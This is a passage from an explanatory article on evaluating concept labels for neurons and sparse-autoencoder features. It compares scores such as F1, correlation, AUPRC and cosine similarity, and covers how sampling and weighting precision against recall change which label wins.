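| **Spearman correlation** | 64% | 49% | fails both tests |

Spearman correlation compares ranks instead of values, so it depends largely on the order of the many inactive inputs. Oikarinen and colleagues call two further scores borderline, including inverse AUPRC, which passes their tests for rare units but not for a unit active on half of all inputs.

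This list includes several scores from earlier sections. Detection tests usually report balanced accuracy or AUROC. CoSy's two scores are an inverse AUROC and a mean activation difference. He and colleagues also ran an input-based test, which uses only the sign of such a difference.

The averages hide a poor result for F1 on the output neurons of a network that classifies places, where removing half the marks lowered F1 for only 57% of neurons. A likely cause is the activation threshold. Suppose the threshold leaves A inputs active and C inputs contain the concept. Removing half the marks then multiplies F1 by about (A + C)/(2A + C). This factor is 2/3 if A equals C, as for the ideal unit, but 0.99 if the threshold is so strict that A is only a hundredth of C. Chance can easily hide such a small fall. Correlation, which doesn't use a threshold, fell for 99% of the same neurons.

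F1 also works badly for units that are active very often. Let u be the share of texts that don't fit the label but still activate the unit. Adding random texts to a label increases F1 whenever 2u is greater than the current F1, because each added text contributes an average of 2u to the numerator and 1 to the denominator. For the "stop" feature, u is below 0.001, so adding random texts lowers F1. For the feature that is active on about 40% of tokens, u is around 0.4, so adding them would raise any F1 below 0.8. Correlation is safer for such units because the label "any text" makes the same prediction everywhere, so its covariance with the activations is zero and it gets no credit.

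### Sampling can spoil a good score

Correlation passes both tests on a full dataset but fails on a top-and-random sample. In the simulation, doubling the marks of an ideal unit that is active on 1% of inputs lowered the rescaled correlation by 0.148 with uniform sampling, but by only 0.003 with top-and-random sampling.

The random inputs rarely include a counterexample, which is also why broad labels pass detection tests. With 25 random contexts, the label "the word stop" has about an 82% chance of a perfect correlation, although its correlation in the corpus is only 0.45. Oikarinen and colleagues think this explains the low F1 in the audit by Huang and colleagues.

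Whether a score can detect a broad label depends on the sample as well as the formula. Correlation, F1 and AUPRC may miss broad labels, as recall does, when a paper computes them on a sample rich in activating text without weighting it to represent the corpus.

### Random changes and real concepts

The errors in real labels are systematic. "Stop after don't" leaves out one coherent group of contexts, and a person who finds "dog" too narrow will replace it with "animal" rather than add random other things to it. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore repeated the tests on an ImageNet classifier, using WordNet, a database that arranges word meanings in a hierarchy. They replaced each class with its smallest superclass for the extra-labels test, and each superclass with its largest subclass for the missing-labels test.

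The same scores passed when the tests used real superclasses and subclasses instead of random changes. F1 fell for 99.8% of neurons when a superclass replaced the class, and for 92% when a subclass replaced the superclass. Oikarinen and colleagues describe the results as essentially identical to those from random changes, but balanced accuracy fell for 65% of neurons when they used real superclasses and for none when they randomly doubled the number of positive labels.

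This probably has more to do with the cut-off than with meaning. Each ImageNet class makes up about 0.1% of the images, so doubling the marks lowers an ideal neuron's score by 0.0005, which is below the cut-off. For a superclass with three or more classes, the drop is just over 0.001, which is above it. A drop of 0.001 is still far too small to be useful when the ratings contain any noise, so the higher figure is no reason to trust balanced accuracy.

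### Ranking labels for units with known concepts

The two tests show whether a score falls when a good label gets worse. Oikarinen and colleagues also checked whether each score gives the right label a higher value than the many wrong ones. They used units whose concept is already known, such as the output neurons of an image classifier. They scored every pairing of a unit with a concept, then used AUPRC to measure how consistently the correct pairings scored highest. A perfect ranking gets 1 and a random one gets nearly 0.

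| Score | Average of ten settings | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | ImageNet, classes and superclasses |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correlation** | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| **Cosine similarity** | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| **AUPRC** | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| **F1 and IoU** | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| **Precision** | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| **Balanced accuracy** | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| **AUROC** | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
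| **Recall** | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| **Correlation, top-and-random** | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.44 |

The last two columns use the same network and the same human annotations. With only the 1,000 classes, even recall does almost perfectly, because no class contains another and every wrong label is unrelated to the unit. Adding 400 superclasses introduces labels that are too broad or too narrow. Recall then ranks labels much less accurately, because "animal" has at least as high a recall for a dog neuron as "dog" does. An evaluation whose wrong labels are all unrelated to the unit can therefore make almost any score look reliable.

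Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that correlation did best because it uses the size of each activation, while F1 first reduces each activation to yes or no. F1 beat precision alone by only 0.01 on average, so this experiment is much weaker evidence for F1 than the two tests.

AUPRC did well throughout, but McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* that it is not always better than AUROC when positives are rare, contrary to a common view in machine learning. They show that AUPRC can unduly favor improvements in groups where positives are more common. For example, if a unit activated more often in computer code than in prose, AUPRC might increase more after a revision that improved the label for code than after one that improved it equally for prose. This doesn't contradict the results on broad labels, but it is a reason to check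 different kinds of text separately.

### The weakness of cosine similarity

Cosine similarity passes both tests and comes second in the ranking, yet it has a serious flaw. It is the same as correlation except that it does not subtract the averages:

cosine = Σ aᵢcᵢ / √(Σaᵢ² × Σcᵢ²)

Adding a constant to all of a unit's activations therefore changes the score. If the "stop" feature has an activation of 1 in its 200 contexts and 0 elsewhere, the correct label has a cosine similarity of 1. Adding 1 to every activation changes these values to 2 and 1, which lowers the correct label's score to 0.09 and raises the score for "any text" to 0.999.

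Oikarinen and colleagues produced this effect in a model that recognizes bird attributes such as wing color. Adding 1 to all the activations lowered cosine similarity's score in the known-concept ranking from 0.90 to 0.04, while correlation's score stayed at 0.89. An evaluation should not depend on a hidden neuron's average activation, which has no functional importance because the next layer can cancel any constant added to it. The flaw matters less for SAE features, which are zero on most text and so have averages close to zero.

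Oikarinen and colleagues note that a score that fails either test is unreliable alone, but that passing both does not make a score good. Cosine similarity also illustrates this limit. The known-concept ranking is a further check, but it relies mostly on output neurons, and hidden neurons or SAE features may behave differently. The hidden neurons in the two tests had no known concepts, so Oikarinen and colleagues chose the concept with the highest IoU for each neuron. This favors IoU and F1, because almost any change to the best match will lower the score that selected it.

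*Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls this work a good starting point that still lacks a rigorous theory. It treats finding a concept for a neuron as learning in reverse and derives limits on how much a score measured on one dataset can differ from the score on new data. The limits hold for any set of concepts and ignore relations between them, such as "dog" being a kind of "animal", so they may be looser than necessary.

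### Pairing scores with opposite biases

F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, passes both tests even though precision and recall each fail one. Oikarinen and colleagues also took the harmonic mean of other pairs of scores. The pairs with opposite biases, such as AUROC and inverse AUROC, passed both tests on ideal units. Recall with AUROC still missed broad labels, because both scores miss them, and precision with inverse balanced accuracy still missed narrow ones.

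The results on real units were less even. The combined score for precision and balanced accuracy fell for only 64% of hidden neurons in the missing-labels test. Recall combined with inverse AUROC scored 0.89 in one known-concept ranking, but 0.01 when a model supplied the concept marks instead of people. Balanced accuracy combined with inverse balanced accuracy was the most consistent. It passed every test and scored slightly above F1 in the rankings on ImageNet classes (0.89) and superclasses (0.70).

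This last pair ranks the "stop" labels correctly but with a small gap between them. "The word stop" scores 0.75, the harmonic mean of 0.996 and 0.6, and "stop after don't" scores 0.89. Their F1 scores are further apart, at 0.33 and 0.75. The pair's scores are high because half of each part comes from true negatives, which are plentiful for any rare unit. The pairs are mainly useful for evaluators who already have one AUROC from real text and another from generated text, although the two AUROCs may describe different kinds of text.

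### Weighting the errors by use

F1 gives precision and recall equal importance, which may not suit the purpose of the label. A weighted version lets the evaluator choose a number α between 0 and 1:

F_α = 1 / (α/precision + (1 − α)/recall) = TP / (TP + αFP + (1 − α)FN)

The second form gives each false positive a weight of α and each missed activation a weight of 1 − α. Setting α = 0.5 gives F1. The data cannot determine α. *Selecting a classification performance measure* (2024) says that it has to come from external considerations, and Hand and colleagues treat matching the measure to the objective as the overriding concern.

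| Score | Relative weight of a missed activation | "the word stop" | "stop after don't" |
|---|---|---|---|
| **α = 0.8** | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.88 |
| **α = 0.5 (F1)** | 1 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| **α = 0.2 (often called F2)** | 4 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| **α = 0.1** | 9 | 0.71 | 0.63 |

The two labels tie at α = 1/7, where a missed activation counts six times as much as a false positive. F2, a standard choice when recall matters more than precision, still scores the narrow label higher.

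The right α depends on how people use the unit. Suppose a company monitors a chatbot with a feature labeled "harmful requests" and raises an alarm whenever it activates. A harmful request that doesn't activate the feature goes unnoticed and lowers the label's precision. A harmless request that does activate it causes a false alarm and lowers the label's recall. If missed requests are worse than false alarms, α should be high. This reverses the usual advice to favor recall in monitoring, because here the prediction is the label. The usual advice treats the feature as the classifier.

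Switching a feature off to edit a model affects every text on which the feature is active, including texts the label leaves out. A researcher who trusted the label "stop after don't" would not expect the edit to change how the model handles "won't stop". Recall deserves more weight when such side effects are the main worry. When precision is low, the edit won't affect texts that fit the label but never activated the feature.

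Recall also matters more to a researcher who studies one output by reading the labels of all the features active on it. Every feature on the list is active, so the researcher only needs to know whether its label is true of the text. But α still cannot be zero, because the label "any text" would then get a perfect score despite being uninformative.

If an evaluator can estimate how much harm each error does, it is better to add up the harm than to choose α. "The word stop" produces 800 false positives and misses nothing, while "stop after don't" misses 80 activations and produces no false positives. The broad label does less harm only if a missed activation is more than ten times as harmful as a false positive. The weighted score switches to the broad label at a ratio of six because it also compares the errors with the number of true positives, which is higher for the broad label.

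Precision and recall are more useful as separate scores when the evaluator wants to revise a label. An F1 of 0.33 could mean a precision of 0.2 and a recall of 1 or the reverse, and the two cases require opposite changes. Separate scores are also more useful in public collections of labels, whose users have different purposes. If a website published both scores for each label, a monitoring team and a model editor could each apply their own α, which they cannot do with F1 alone. Similarly, for evaluations of whole SAEs, according to *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), SAEBench's metrics cannot be unified into one score, so the right metric depends on the researcher's priority.
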